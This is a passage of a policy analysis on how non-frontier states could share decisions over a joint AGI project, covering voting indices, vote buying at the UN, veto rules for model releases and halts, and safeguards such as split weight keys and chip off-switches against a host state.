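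The choice of index also affects the measured power. The main alternative, the Shapley–Shubik index, puts the members in every possible order and counts how often each member's vote takes the total over the threshold. For the four blocs in MacAskill's plan, it gives similar results: 67%, 17%, 0% and 17%, in the order of the threshold table. But in Petróczy's example of one member with 20% of the votes and 100 small members sharing the rest, the large member has 74% of the power on the Banzhaf index and 25% on the Shapley–Shubik index. Petróczy and Leech both prefer the Banzhaf index, partly because it agreed better with independent evidence about the influence of large shareholders in companies.

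Neither index takes account of what the members want. Reynaud, Thimann and Gatarek (2007), in *Proximity and Linkages among Coalition Participants*, object that the Banzhaf index treats voters as symmetric, although some countries are much more likely to vote together than others. The political scientists Garrett and Tsebelis go further, arguing that such indices explain nothing about how the EU makes decisions. Leech answers that the indices are meant for designing institutions, not for predicting behaviour.

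That is a fair defence, but a government deciding whether to join an AI project also needs the prediction. The eight smaller founders in MacAskill's plan are all American allies. If they always sided with Washington, the buyers' 20% of the power would give them no influence.

### How powerful members get their way without a vote

Both kinds of index assume that members vote. The IMF's board seldom votes, and Intelsat's interim committee settled most matters by agreement. In *Informal governance in international organizations*, the political scientist Randall Stone (2013) points out that many international organisations never vote or are almost always unanimous. He thinks we can learn little from models of majority voting about how much influence powerful countries have there.

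Stone distinguishes formal power, such as votes and committee seats, from two other kinds. Structural power comes from having a good alternative to the organisation, especially one that would hurt the other members. Informal power is the ability to get results outside normal channels, for example by lobbying the head of the organisation. Powerful countries have better information and easier access to key staff, and other members often defer to them to avoid a confrontation.

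Stone attributes this to a bargain. A state that could manage without the organisation can't credibly promise to obey rules that would badly damage its interests. The other members therefore let it take temporary control when it cares intensely about an issue, and in return they get more formal power over ordinary business than their strength would earn them. If the leading state interferes too often, the organisation loses its legitimacy and the weaker members may leave. The leading state may itself leave if interfering becomes too burdensome.

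Stone's main evidence comes from the IMF. For *Controlling Institutions*, he used its archives, interviews with its staff and directors, and its records of loan conditions, and studied five financial crises, including those in Mexico, South Korea and Russia in the 1990s. He argues that a weak Executive Board and a strong management give the United States a back channel for controlling the organisation. He predicts that Washington will use this channel mainly to get exceptions to the rules for important countries that urgently need money. In earlier work, he found that governments receiving more American aid got lighter punishments when they broke their IMF loan conditions.

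A frontier state would have an excellent alternative to a joint AI project, since it could build the model alone. If Stone is right, such a state might offer other states generous voting rights on ordinary business and still expect to get its way over the model that mattered most. The United States would also find it easy to use informal influence in a project like MacAskill's, because the developer would probably be an American company. US officials would know its executives and engineers better than a delegate from New Zealand would.

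Stone argues that powerful states can use informal influence most easily where an executive has wide discretion, and least easily where judges must justify their decisions with legal reasoning, as in trade disputes. He also expects formal rules to matter more as American power declines. Because states such as Japan and Brazil have little informal influence, he regards their formal privileges in international organisations as a significant part of their national power.

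### Buying votes on the Security Council

The ten elected members of the UN Security Council are a good test of whether a weak vote is worth having. On the Shapley–Shubik index, each has less than 0.2% of the voting power, compared with 19.6% for each permanent member. If only formal voting power mattered, nobody would pay much for an elected member's support.

Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, found that the United States does seem to pay Council members. Using data from 1946 to 2001, they compared the American aid each developing country received when it was on the Council with what it received at other times, allowing for worldwide yearly changes and regional trends. Holding a seat was associated with an average increase of 59% in American aid, though this estimate is significant only at the 10% level.

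The pattern over time is more convincing. Kuziemko and Werker sorted years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Security Council. Members serving in the years with the most coverage got nearly 170% more American aid, while those serving in the years with the least got almost no extra aid. Countries campaign for seats years ahead and can't know when a crisis will come, so this difference is unlikely to reflect a lasting advantage of the countries that win elections. Aid also rose in the year a country was elected and fell back almost as soon as the country left the Council.

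Aid from UN agencies rose by 8% on average, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but by 53% in the busiest years. UNICEF, where the United States has long had great influence, seemed to account for the increase.

IMF lending shows a similar pattern. *Does Membership on the UN Security Council Influence IMF Decisions?* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2006) studied 191 countries from 1951 to 2004 and found that a temporary Council seat raised a country's probability of getting an IMF programme by about 20 percent. It also found evidence that members' programmes had fewer conditions, though their loans were no larger.

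Dreher and his co-authors give Tanzania, which joined the Council in 1975, as one example. That year it voted with the United States, Japan, Britain and France on every resolution that passed, and the IMF agreed to lend it money on easy terms. In 1976 Tanzania supported several resolutions on which the United States abstained, two of them condemning South African attacks on its neighbours. The IMF never paid out the loan. Dreher and his co-authors admit that such stories may be circumstantial.

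But a later study, *Buying Votes and International Organizations* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2018), suggests that the rewards do depend on how members vote. It matched aid and loans to Security Council votes from 1960 to 2015. When they voted with the United States, American allies got more bilateral aid and countries less close to it got IMF loans. Temporary members that voted against the United States got neither.

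Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2008), in *Global Horse Trading*, suggest that the United States pays for Security Council votes it rarely needs because it wants a few spare votes as insurance and because a nearly unanimous Council makes an action look more legitimate. They cite research by Chapman and Reiter showing that the Council's support can add up to nine points to an American president's approval rating. A voting index doesn't measure the value of these extra votes, because it counts a motion that passes by one vote the same as one that passes unanimously.

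These studies are only partly encouraging for non-frontier states. They show that a leading state can value a vote far more than its formal weight suggests, but the member that sells its vote gets money, while the buyer gets the decision it wanted. In an AI body, Washington could offer chips or access to its best models, and it could threaten to withdraw that access, as it did for other reasons in June 2026. A government that traded its vote might benefit, but its neighbours would still face any risks from the release.

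Secret ballots might deter vote buying, since a buyer wants proof of how a member voted, which the Security Council's open votes provide. But secrecy would not be reliable among only a few dozen governments. The result of the IAEA's closed vote on Iran, for example, soon reached the press.

### What a seat brings besides the vote

Defenders of formal representation reply that members do more than vote. Kuziemko and Werker note that Security Council members get access to information and take turns as president, a role that gives some control over the agenda and the order of votes on amendments. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland add that members see sensitive documents and that much of the real negotiation happens in a private room next to the public chamber.

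The vote seems to explain the extra aid better than publicity does. A seat also gives a poor country the chance to tell the world what it needs, which could explain the aid without any vote-buying. But Kuziemko and Werker found that aid fell after a country left the Council and depended strongly on whether there was a crisis. If greater awareness were the cause, aid should have stayed high and depended less on crises.

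The World Bank offers better evidence for the defenders. Stone summarises research by Morrison, who found that the Bank used to favour developing countries on its Executive Board when it made loans, so a seat evidently brought some benefit even though the board rarely held formal votes. But the advantage declined after institutional reforms, which Morrison attributes to skilful informal pressure from the United States and other leading donors, who could thus take the benefit away while leaving the seats in place.

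Some countries also spend money to get onto the Security Council. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) reports that states which give more aid are more likely to win election. Donors are unlikely to want a seat in order to receive aid, so they presumably want status, information or influence. This shows only that governments believe a seat is valuable. To find out whether it gives them influence, researchers would need to compare the Council's decisions with what each member wanted beforehand, and those preferences are much harder to measure than aid.

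The argument from bargaining is more theoretical. Leech thinks that IMF members rarely vote because they already know how a vote would go, and that voting strength therefore shapes their negotiations. He compares them to large shareholders, who influence a company's managers without often voting against them. Kurz, Mayer and Napel similarly suggest that a consensus may reflect the result members expect from a vote. If so, a member needs some real voting power to influence the negotiations. The states in good standing under MacAskill's two-thirds rule could threaten to vote against a motion, but the other blocs could ignore the threat if they voted together.

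A member that loses every vote can still benefit from the information it receives. A government that learned of a model's hacking abilities a month before release could use the time to patch its hospitals' software, even if it had lost the vote on the release. Getting information doesn't require a vote, since a body can share it with invited guests, as the council in MIRI's draft treaty could. But the council could stop inviting them, whereas a treaty could guarantee every board member the same documents.

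## Whether more vetoes make AI decisions safer or only slower

A veto lets even a small state block a decision alone, whereas a few votes may never change a result. Vetoes would therefore be very valuable to non-frontier states. But each additional veto makes it harder for an AI body to decide anything. If models need the body's approval before release, more vetoes could mean that fewer dangerous models are approved. If the body has to vote to stop a model, more vetoes could mean that it fails to stop dangerous ones.

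### Decision costs and exploitation costs

Posner and Alan Sykes compare voting rules by two kinds of cost. Decision costs are the time and effort needed to get enough states to agree. Exploitation costs are the losses that a majority can impose on the states it outvotes. Raising the required majority from half towards unanimity increases decision costs, because more states must agree, and reduces exploitation costs, because the majority can outvote fewer states.

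One theory predicts that groups of similar states will choose weaker decision rules. If so, an AI body that included both the United States and China would probably choose a strict rule and accept the delays, because its members would be so different. The theory's proponents find every existing system unsatisfactory, mainly because it is hard to design one that combines efficient decisions with protection for members.

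Frontier and non-frontier states both have reason to fear exploitation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers AI chips with built-in rules that states could update together, warns that other states might adopt a rule to slow a type of chip or model that mainly one country uses. They might do so to force a leading developer's home state to share its technology. Major states would therefore probably insist on a veto. A non-frontier state worries instead that the majority will approve a model whose risks fall mainly on others, such as one that is good at breaking into the outdated software its hospitals still use.

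### What the studies of international organisations found

*Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) collected the original voting rules of 266 organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. About 44% used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 18% weighted votes. The predicted probability that an organisation required unanimity was 48 percentage points higher if it dealt with security. Organisations with more founding members were less likely to require unanimity. For those outside security and economics, the probability was about 50% with five founding members and close to zero with more than forty.

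These patterns fit the theory, since states want a veto when their core interests are at stake and avoid giving one to forty other states. But the data cover only what founders chose and don't measure how well the organisations then worked. Blake and Payton's claim that unanimity often leads to gridlock comes from earlier research and theory.

Panke, Polat and Hohlstein (2022) surveyed about 1,000 delegates from some 50 organisations on how well their own organisation performed. According to Forethought's summary, delegates rated organisations with consensus rules worse at solving problems, and those with autonomous secretariats better. These ratings are opinions, and organisations with consensus rules may also have taken on harder problems.

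*Decision-making in international organizations* (Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues, 2021) measured how fast the number of decisions made by each of 30 organisations grew from 1980 to 2011. Organisations that gave up more national vetoes increased their output more in the long run. For example, after the EU extended majority voting in 2009, its output rose by about 120 decisions between 2010 and 2011, slightly less than the paper's model predicted.

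Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that vetoes reduce how many decisions an organisation makes. Neither measured whether the extra decisions made with fewer vetoes were good, which matters more for AI than their number.

States nevertheless keep choosing consensus. Gould (2016), in *What Consensus?*, coded the rules of 219 organisations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in consensus decision-making. Maggi and Morelli (2006) offer one explanation in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*. In their model, nobody can force a sovereign state to obey a vote, and unanimity is the best rule in a wide range of conditions because a state that has agreed to a decision has less reason to ignore it.

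### Blocking a release and blocking a halt

Suppose nine states must decide whether a developer may release a model, and each judges the model independently. Each state wrongly objects to a safe model 10% of the time and recognises a dangerous one 60% of the time.

Suppose nine states judge each model independently, and each has a 10% chance of blocking a safe model and a 60% chance of blocking a dangerous one. If any one state can veto a release, the chance of blocking a safe model is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%, and the chance of blocking a dangerous one is 1 − 0.4⁹, or more than 99.9%. If blocking takes at least four states, those chances fall to about 1% and 90%.

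Now suppose the model is already running and will continue unless the states vote to halt it. If any one state can veto the halt, all nine must recognise the danger, and the chance of that is 0.6⁹, or 1%. The single-state veto that stopped nearly every dangerous release would therefore keep nearly every dangerous model running. The table compares the rules by how many states must object before the model stops.

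| Objections needed | Rule with this effect | Safe models stopped | Dangerous models stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any state can veto a release | 61% | 99.97% |
| 2 | Any two can block a release | 23% | 99.6% |
| 3 | Any three can block a release | 5% | 97.5% |
| 4 | Any four can block a release | 0.8% | 90% |
| 5 | A simple majority decides | 0.09% | 73% |
| 6 | Any four can block a halt | 0.006% | 48% |
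| 9 | Any state can veto a halt | One in a billion | 1% |

Whether a single state should be able to veto a release depends on how common and how harmful dangerous models are. Suppose one proposed release in ten is dangerous. Reducing the number of objections needed to block a release from four to three then blocks about five more safe models for each extra dangerous one, while reducing it from two to one blocks nearly a thousand. The last reduction matters only when exactly one of the nine states objects, and in this example that state is nearly always mistaken. A government that expects a dangerous release to kill millions might still accept a single veto, but requiring two or three objections would give it most of the protection and block far fewer safe models.

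Blocking a release is not always the cautious choice. A new version may fix a flaw in the model people already use, and a veto would then keep the flawed version in service. The developer might also keep using the blocked model in its own research.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) argues for binding vetoes over AI at specific decision points, citing nuclear non-proliferation, export controls and ethics boards for research on people as precedents. An ethics board makes caution the default, because a study cannot begin until the board approves it. But researchers usually need approval from only one board or a few, and exporters apply to one government. These precedents support requiring permission more than they support giving many states the power to refuse it.

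### Why real votes are not independent

The nine governments would probably rely on many of the same test results, often from the developer, and so make the same mistakes. If all nine always voted alike, every rule in the table would stop 10% of safe models and 60% of dangerous ones.

Alliances have a similar effect. If the nine states voted as three blocs of three, a single veto would still stop 94% of dangerous models, but the four-state rule would stop only 65%, because two blocs would have to see the danger. A body that wants to avoid single vetoes therefore needs members that can test models themselves and are willing to disagree with their allies.

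States may also vote strategically. Bouton's *What's the optimal voting rule in systems with a veto power?* describes a finding from jury research that jurors who vote strategically are more likely to convict an innocent person when conviction must be unanimous than under majority rule. A juror with doubts knows that one vote for acquittal matters only if everyone else votes to convict, and may conclude that the others must have seen strong evidence. In the AI example, a state with a worrying test result could reason that the other eight approvals outweigh it. If all nine states had a worrying result and reasoned this way, they would unanimously approve a dangerous model.

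Bouton and two co-authors suggest keeping the veto but counting abstentions against a proposal, so that it fails if any state vetoes it or if abstentions exceed a set number. A state with doubts about a release could then abstain without blocking it single-handedly, but enough abstentions would still stop it. The rule did well in their laboratory experiments. The EU has a version of it for foreign policy, under which a proposal fails if more than a third of members formally abstain.

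### Deadlock at the Security Council

The great powers insisted on their Security Council vetoes, smaller states insisted on the nine-vote threshold, and Forethought describes the result as "gridlock by default".

On 30 October 2026 the UN Security Council voted on the future of the peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara, a territory that Morocco claims and an independence movement contests. The mission's mandate was about to expire. Lederer (2026) reported in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* that the United States proposed a resolution backing Moroccan sovereignty, which would have closed the mission at the end of April 2027 and replaced it with a political one. Russia vetoed it and then proposed a simple one-year extension, which failed with three votes in favour, one against and eleven abstentions.

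Both drafts would have kept the peacekeepers in place for at least six more months. Neither passed, so the mandate ran out the next day, after 35 years. By 5 November the mission was preparing to send staff home and close a dozen facilities, according to the Associated Press's *UN's peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara enters liquidation phase after mandate expires* (2026).

The veto was only half the cause, since the Russian draft also failed, for lack of votes, and the United States did not need to veto it. Because there was an expiry date, the deadlock ended something that had gone on for decades, whereas deadlock usually preserves whatever is already happening.

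Drafters of an AI treaty could use expiry dates to determine what happens when states deadlock. If a licence to run a powerful model expired after one year unless states voted to renew it, deadlock would shut the model down, whereas a one-year ban would lapse, allowing the model to run. A government that fears dangerous models more than delay should therefore prefer licences that expire and bans that stay in force until repealed.

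### Months of diplomacy and weeks between models

The model Google released on 18 November 2026 was its fourth in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic and OpenAI had also released new flagship models that month. A body that took sixty days to decide on each model would still have been considering Google's first when the fourth was ready.

Sixty days would be fast for a diplomatic decision. The IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council almost fifteen months after finding it in breach of its obligations, and Forethought cites one to two years for an IAEA project. Although a war intervened in the Iranian case, no IAEA board member has a veto, so abolishing vetoes would not by itself bring decisions down to a few weeks.

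It is impractical for dozens of governments to vote on every model. They could instead vote on the tests that models must pass, leave routine approvals to staff, and vote on a model only when it fails a test or has a worrying new ability. A veto over changes to the tests would cause less delay than a veto over each release, but if one state could block every revision, the tests would become outdated and dangerous to rely on.

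### Vetoes as bargaining chips

A state can also use a veto over AI decisions to get something unrelated to safety. In September 2020, Cyprus held up EU sanctions on officials in Belarus, although it supported them, because it wanted the EU to take a harder line on Turkey's gas drilling near the island. The EU did not impose the sanctions until October, nearly two months after the disputed Belarusian election that prompted them.

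A veto over AI releases would be even more valuable for winning unrelated concessions, because a developer loses money and perhaps its lead with every week of delay. A member could hold up a harmless medical model until the United States lifted a tariff. Such concessions might be a poor country's best reason to want a veto, and elected members of the UN Security Council already seem to get more aid. But a state that trades its consent for concessions may do so for a dangerous model too. Leading states would also foresee these demands and be less likely to grant the veto.

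Requiring four objections instead of one makes it harder to trade a veto for concessions, since four governments would have to agree on what to ask for. The treaty could also require a state to give a safety reason for its veto and let independent experts publish their opinion of it. The UN has a mild version of this. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) describes the General Assembly meeting on 1 October to examine the veto that Russia and China had cast two weeks earlier. The Assembly can embarrass the states responsible, but it cannot overturn a veto.

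### Ways to decide faster

A time limit helps only if the treaty specifies what happens when it expires. Intelsat's 60-day rule made some decisions easier to pass, which suited a project that had to move quickly. If the Seabed Council doesn't act within a similar period, a mining plan that its experts have endorsed goes ahead. The same rule for AI releases would let a developer's allies get a release approved by stalling. Automatic refusal would be safer, but it would let opponents block a release by stalling.

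*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 proposal for rules built into chips, suggests a compromise. All the approving states would have to sign any new rules, which would expire after, say, three months. A majority could extend the current rules but not change them. Each major state could still refuse a new restriction, but none could make the system lapse by withholding its signature.

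In an emergency, a small group of states could have the power to halt a model briefly. Suppose any three of the nine states could stop it for two weeks, after which a majority would have to vote to continue the halt. By the table's figures, this rule would catch 97.5% of dangerous models and wrongly interrupt 5% of safe ones, delaying each of those by two weeks. A majority would recognise only 73% of the dangerous models on the original evidence, but inspectors would have had two weeks to find more evidence before the vote. The rules would need to prevent the same three states from repeatedly renewing the halt without new evidence.

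Even three governments may be too slow when an AI agent is already inside someone else's network, so technical staff might need the power to order the first halt. The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does something similar, and it also requires only a small number of states to approve changes so that the agreement can adapt quickly.

The evidence on delegation is mixed. Panke and her co-authors found that delegates rated organisations with autonomous secretariats more highly, whereas Sommerer and colleagues found that delegating more authority to international staff generally went with slower growth in decisions. They suggest this may be because governments spend scarce time supervising the staff. The effect was less negative where outside groups such as scientists and charities had more access to the organisation, and positive where that access was very high. But they counted only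 the decisions of each organisation's main body, so their result is weak evidence about how fast staff could act in an emergency.

States can also use vetoes to block the appointment of staff with real power. At the World Trade Organization, rulings on trade disputes take effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them, so the losing state cannot block a ruling alone. But appointing appeal judges required consensus, and the United States refused to agree to new ones. By December 2019 too few judges remained to hear an appeal, so a losing state could avoid a ruling by appealing it. A frontier state could disable an AI inspectorate in the same way if the treaty let one member block the appointment of the inspectorate's director.

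## Whether a vote can bind the state that holds the models

Suppose the members of a joint AGI project vote against deploying a model, and the United States is on the losing side. The model may still be in an American data centre, maintained by American engineers. The US government could accept the result, or it could take over the data centre and deploy the model anyway. The other members could protest, withhold chips or leave the project, but the United States would still have the model. Some proposals therefore add physical safeguards against the host.

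### The safeguards in MacAskill's draft

The joint project that MacAskill proposed for Forethought would have three safeguards. Half of the project's computing power would be in founding countries other than the United States. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them. MacAskill wants the switches and the encryption in case the United States tries to take full control of the data centres after creating AGI. Of the three safeguards, the draft treaty in his appendix keeps only the split of computing power.

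That split would protect the other founders less than it seems to. A government that seized the American half could run the finished model on it. Training a successor would be harder, but perhaps not for long. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, the estimate MIRI's draft treaty relies on, losing half the computing power would delay the government by about seven and a half months. It could also take over commercial data centres on its territory.

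MacAskill doesn't specify whether one founder could trigger a kill switch alone. If it could, New Zealand could shut down a project in which it might own 0.2%, and so could anyone who hacked its systems or bribed the right people there. Suppose each founder had a 2% chance per year of triggering its switch by mistake or under someone else's influence. With nine founders, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown in a year would be 17%. If all nine had to agree, the United States could block any shutdown by refusing. Requiring any three to agree would avoid both problems, though three founders might hesitate to act against their main ally.

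MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept shared switches. He suggests a milder version, in which each founder owns a fixed share of the chips and can destroy only its own. No founder could then wreck the whole project, but the United States would keep its chips whatever the others did.

### Splitting a key among nine governments

MacAskill suggests dividing the weights by threshold secret sharing, a technique that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It splits a secret among the members of a group so that only a large enough number of them together can recover it.

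For example, suppose three countries want any two of them to be able to recover the number 7. Someone picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each country one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two countries can draw the line through their points and read off the 7. A country with only one point can't, because lines through that point can cross the axis at any height.

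For six founders out of nine, a curve replaces the line. In the notation of *FLSSM* (2025), a paper on secure machine learning, the curve is

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a₅x⁵ (mod p)

where *s* is the secret, the *a*'s are random numbers and *p* is a large prime. Each founder gets one point. Six points determine the curve and five do not. "Mod *p*" means that numbers wrap around at *p*, like hours on a clock, so five founders together learn nothing about the secret, not even its rough size. A share takes up as much space as the secret itself, so the project would probably encrypt the weights with a short key and divide only the key.

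The United States would then need five other founders to unlock the weights. But any six of the other eight could unlock them without the United States, which Washington would probably find unacceptable. The project could prevent this by giving the United States four shares and the others one each, and requiring nine shares to unlock the weights. The United States would still need five partners, while the other eight together would be one share short.

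The scheme's weakness is that a model's weights have to be decrypted before ordinary chips can run it. Once six founders approve decryption, whoever controls the machine could copy the weights and never need approval again. The host of the training run could copy them even earlier, because they sit unencrypted on its chips before anyone has divided a key. Secret sharing would therefore work best for a finished model that the founders had put into storage, perhaps because they thought it too dangerous to use, and much less well for one that the project's researchers used every day.

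### Running a model without handing it over

Cryptographers can run small calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026), three sites fitted a medical survival model this way and could decrypt the results only if all three took part. Every coefficient matched the unencrypted calculation to within two trillionths. But that model is tiny compared with a frontier system, and Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, consider cryptographic methods too resource-intensive to use at scale.

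One proposal is that no participant should ever hold the whole model. Each runs one part, made up of a few consecutive layers, and passes the results on. A participant could still try to collect all the parts over time by rejoining under new names, so the system keeps changing the weights. It multiplies the last weights of one part by a random matrix *T* and the first weights of the next part by its inverse, *T*⁻¹. The two cancel out, so the model behaves as before, but parts copied at different times no longer work together.

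Long and colleagues tested this on models with up to about 1.5 billion weights. Changing the layers every thirty seconds slowed one model by about 3%. An attacker who stitched together mismatched parts and retrained the result needed at least 60% of the computation required to train from scratch.

The method assumes that most participants are honest and that no attacker has more than a small fraction of the computing power. An American government with half the project's data centres would break the second assumption. The tests also simulated the whole network on a single machine. Long and colleagues warn that a model nobody can extract is also hard to inspect or disable, which is a serious drawback for founders who want to do both.

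A simpler approach is to protect the weights inside the chip. Many processors have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that the machine's other software can't read. Cloud companies use it to assure customers that the company can't see their data. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that designers have increasingly given up resistance to physical attack to keep these areas fast. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) adds that the chip's certificate doesn't show a customer that the building is secure, so the customer has to trust the data centre's operator. A government that has just seized a data centre in defiance of a treaty probably cares less about its reputation than a cloud company does.

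### What the hardware could do in 2026

A host that took over a site could also cut the cable that carried a kill signal. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes chips that need no kill signal because they stop unless they keep receiving permission. Each chip would contain thousands of circuits, each controlling an essential function and counting down an allowance. To renew the allowance, the owner would need a signed, single-use licence. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about half a percent of an Nvidia H100 chip.

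Several governments could share the signing key. If six of the nine founders had to sign, any four could shut down the chips by refusing, and the host could get around the refusal only by attacking the chips. Petrie designed the circuits mainly to withstand a well-funded private group, and treats withstanding a government that physically holds the chips as a more ambitious goal.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms by how close they are to being usable. The table lists the mechanisms most relevant to a host state and the most obvious way that state could get around each.

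| Mechanism | Rating in April 2026 | What the host could do |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visiting data centres | Usable now | Expel them |
| Locating chips by timing their signals | Near-term, for a software version | Use the chips where they are |
| Sealed areas that prove what a chip is running | Needs research | Attack the chip physically |
| Off-switches inside chips | Needs research | Use older chips |
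| Several governments signing off on a training run | Speculative, no prototype | Use chips that need no signature |

The mechanism in the last row is the closest to a decision right but also the least developed. Nobody has settled how to manage the keys or what should happen if one government doesn't answer.

In July 2026, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* described enforcement mechanisms as still largely policy proposals. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure metering on chips, and that wide deployment would take another four years. If the firms had started in April 2026, wide deployment would be complete between late 2031 and 2034. Forethought suggested in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, before that work would be finished.

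### A few sites that many states can switch off

MacAskill would spread the computing power out so that no host has all of it. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy would instead gather most of the world's frontier computing power into a few closely watched sites, far from cities, so that other states could easily stop the work. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) would supervise the training and use of advanced models there. Its executive would have considerable freedom at first, like that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four neighbours under joint control in the 1950s.

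Three kinds of action could halt dangerous work:

- The IOCCR could cut a state off from the best models, then from all advanced models, and finally from computing power. Harsher penalties would need more votes.
- A minority of member states, perhaps 30%, could switch off the chips remotely. Members could also impose a pause against the IOCCR's wishes.
- In extreme cases, a single state could attack a site, with missiles if necessary.

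The 30% rule is the most attractive part for non-frontier states because it would let small countries stop a project without the consent of any great power. Three of nine members could do so, or thirty of a hundred if all had equal weight. The low threshold also makes it harder for a few states to shield a dangerous project. Because member states would control the switches, they could still act if someone captured the IOCCR.

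But the plan would start with existing large training centres, most of them in the two frontier states. Until reliable off-switches exist, the other members would have to rely on the host's cooperation or on force. Barbados and Kenya have no missiles that could reach an American data centre. France and Britain do, but they would be attacking a nuclear-armed ally. The plan's author replies that Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response. But those strikes came after Russia invaded Ukraine, so they are weak evidence of how Washington would react to a French missile. A strike would also come too late if the host had already copied the weights to another site.

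The author wants European governments to announce in advance, in deliberately vague terms, what would lead them to intervene, but is unsure whether the approach as a whole would do more good than harm.

### More places to steal from

Model weights are hard to protect from theft even when they have only one owner. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a RAND report found that stopping determined states from stealing weights may be impossible without government help. A reader of Forethought's Intelsat paper commented that containing the technology in a multilateral project would be hard, if not impossible, and that this alone could make the project undesirable. Forethought replied that the project could limit its membership, require strict security and give founders only encrypted pieces of the weights. It added that member states would have less reason to build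 frontier AI themselves and perhaps publish it.

Dividing a key makes theft harder, because a spy would need shares from six governments instead of one. Running the model in more places, however, adds risk. If each site had a 5% chance per year of losing the weights, one site in each of the nine founding countries would raise the annual risk to 37%. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping weights in a small number of locations, partly because inspectors could then monitor how people use the model. It also warns that securing weights against the most capable states could take many years. The founders therefore have to choose between fewer sites, which give more protection from theft, and more sites, which give more protection from the host state.

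### Seizure and withdrawal

A host state can take over a shared strategic asset, as Egypt did in July 1956 when it nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. The British government owned 44% of the shares, and French investors held most of the rest. When the company's foreign pilots walked out in September, Egypt kept the ships moving with replacements. Britain, France and Israel then invaded, but American pressure forced them to withdraw. Egypt kept the canal and later compensated the shareholders.

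The owners of the Suez Canal had shares, skilled staff and much stronger armies than Egypt, and they still lost it. In an AGI project hosted by the United States, the other founders would face a far more powerful host. Their one advantage would be that a model, unlike a canal, can be copied. If they had a working copy in their own data centres, the United States could not deprive them of it by seizing the American half of the project.

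From 1962, the United States fitted coded locks to nuclear weapons it kept in allied countries in Europe, so that a host that seized one could not readily use it. A nuclear weapon, though, is in storage nearly all the time, so its lock can stay closed.

A host may not need to seize anything to shut out its foreign partners. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an order against Mythos and Fable that applied to all foreign nationals (AsiaOne, 2026, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*). It acted after officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes the main reaction abroad as concern that Washington had a "kill switch" over models. A similar order could lock a joint project's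 foreign engineers out of its American data centres within days.

The United States could also leave. MacAskill's draft has no clause on withdrawal, so it leaves open who would keep the models and the chips. It makes the project the legal owner of the models, but if they were on American soil, the project would depend on American courts or the American government to enforce its rights. The NPT did not stop North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Trade penalties would hurt the United States, but a government that expected the models to make it dominant might accept them.

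### After one member gains a decisive lead

A decisive lead is one so large that the other members could no longer resist the leader even by acting together. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* uses a simple model to examine whether two rival powers would keep an AI agreement. It concludes that both probably would if winning the race were worth about 1.5 times as much to them as the existing balance, breaking the agreement first gave at most a 75% chance of winning, and each saw at least a 10% risk of catastrophe in an open race.

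A rough calculation shows why a large lead matters. Suppose the existing balance is worth 1, victory 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe 0. A state with a 75% chance of winning expects 1.125 from breaking the agreement, before allowing for catastrophe, so a catastrophe risk of just over 11% is enough to make it stay. If its chance of winning rises to 95%, it expects 1.425, and the risk has to be about 30%. If it also values victory at three times the existing balance, the risk has to be about 65%. A leader that trusted its safety research would probably not put the risk that high.

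Rules built into chips could hold for longer, because no state could rewrite them alone. A leader with its own chip factories could make chips without the rules, but that would take time and the others might notice. It would be more dangerous if one state secretly learned to break the chips' locks, because it could then refuse to sign updates for everyone else's chips and become the only state free of the rules. For this reason, according to the same report, an agreement that relies on verification alone would probably be more stable, since the other states could drop their own limits as soon as they caught someone cheating. However, only states with frontier projects could respond this way, and Canada would have no project to speed up.

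Votes that members cast before the lead opened up might still have some effect. The founders in MacAskill's proposal could require that the AI not be loyal to any single country, and a model trained that way might refuse to help its host dominate the others. But a host with the weights and enough computing power could try to retrain the model.

Other states could also ask for the model itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne et al., 2025) describes how a developer could place a model on secure chips in another country. The government there could use the model privately and permanently, but could not copy it, alter it or remove its safeguards. These chips don't exist yet, and Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security. With such chips, the fifteen partner countries would have kept Mythos in June 2026, but they would still have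 depended on Washington for its successor.
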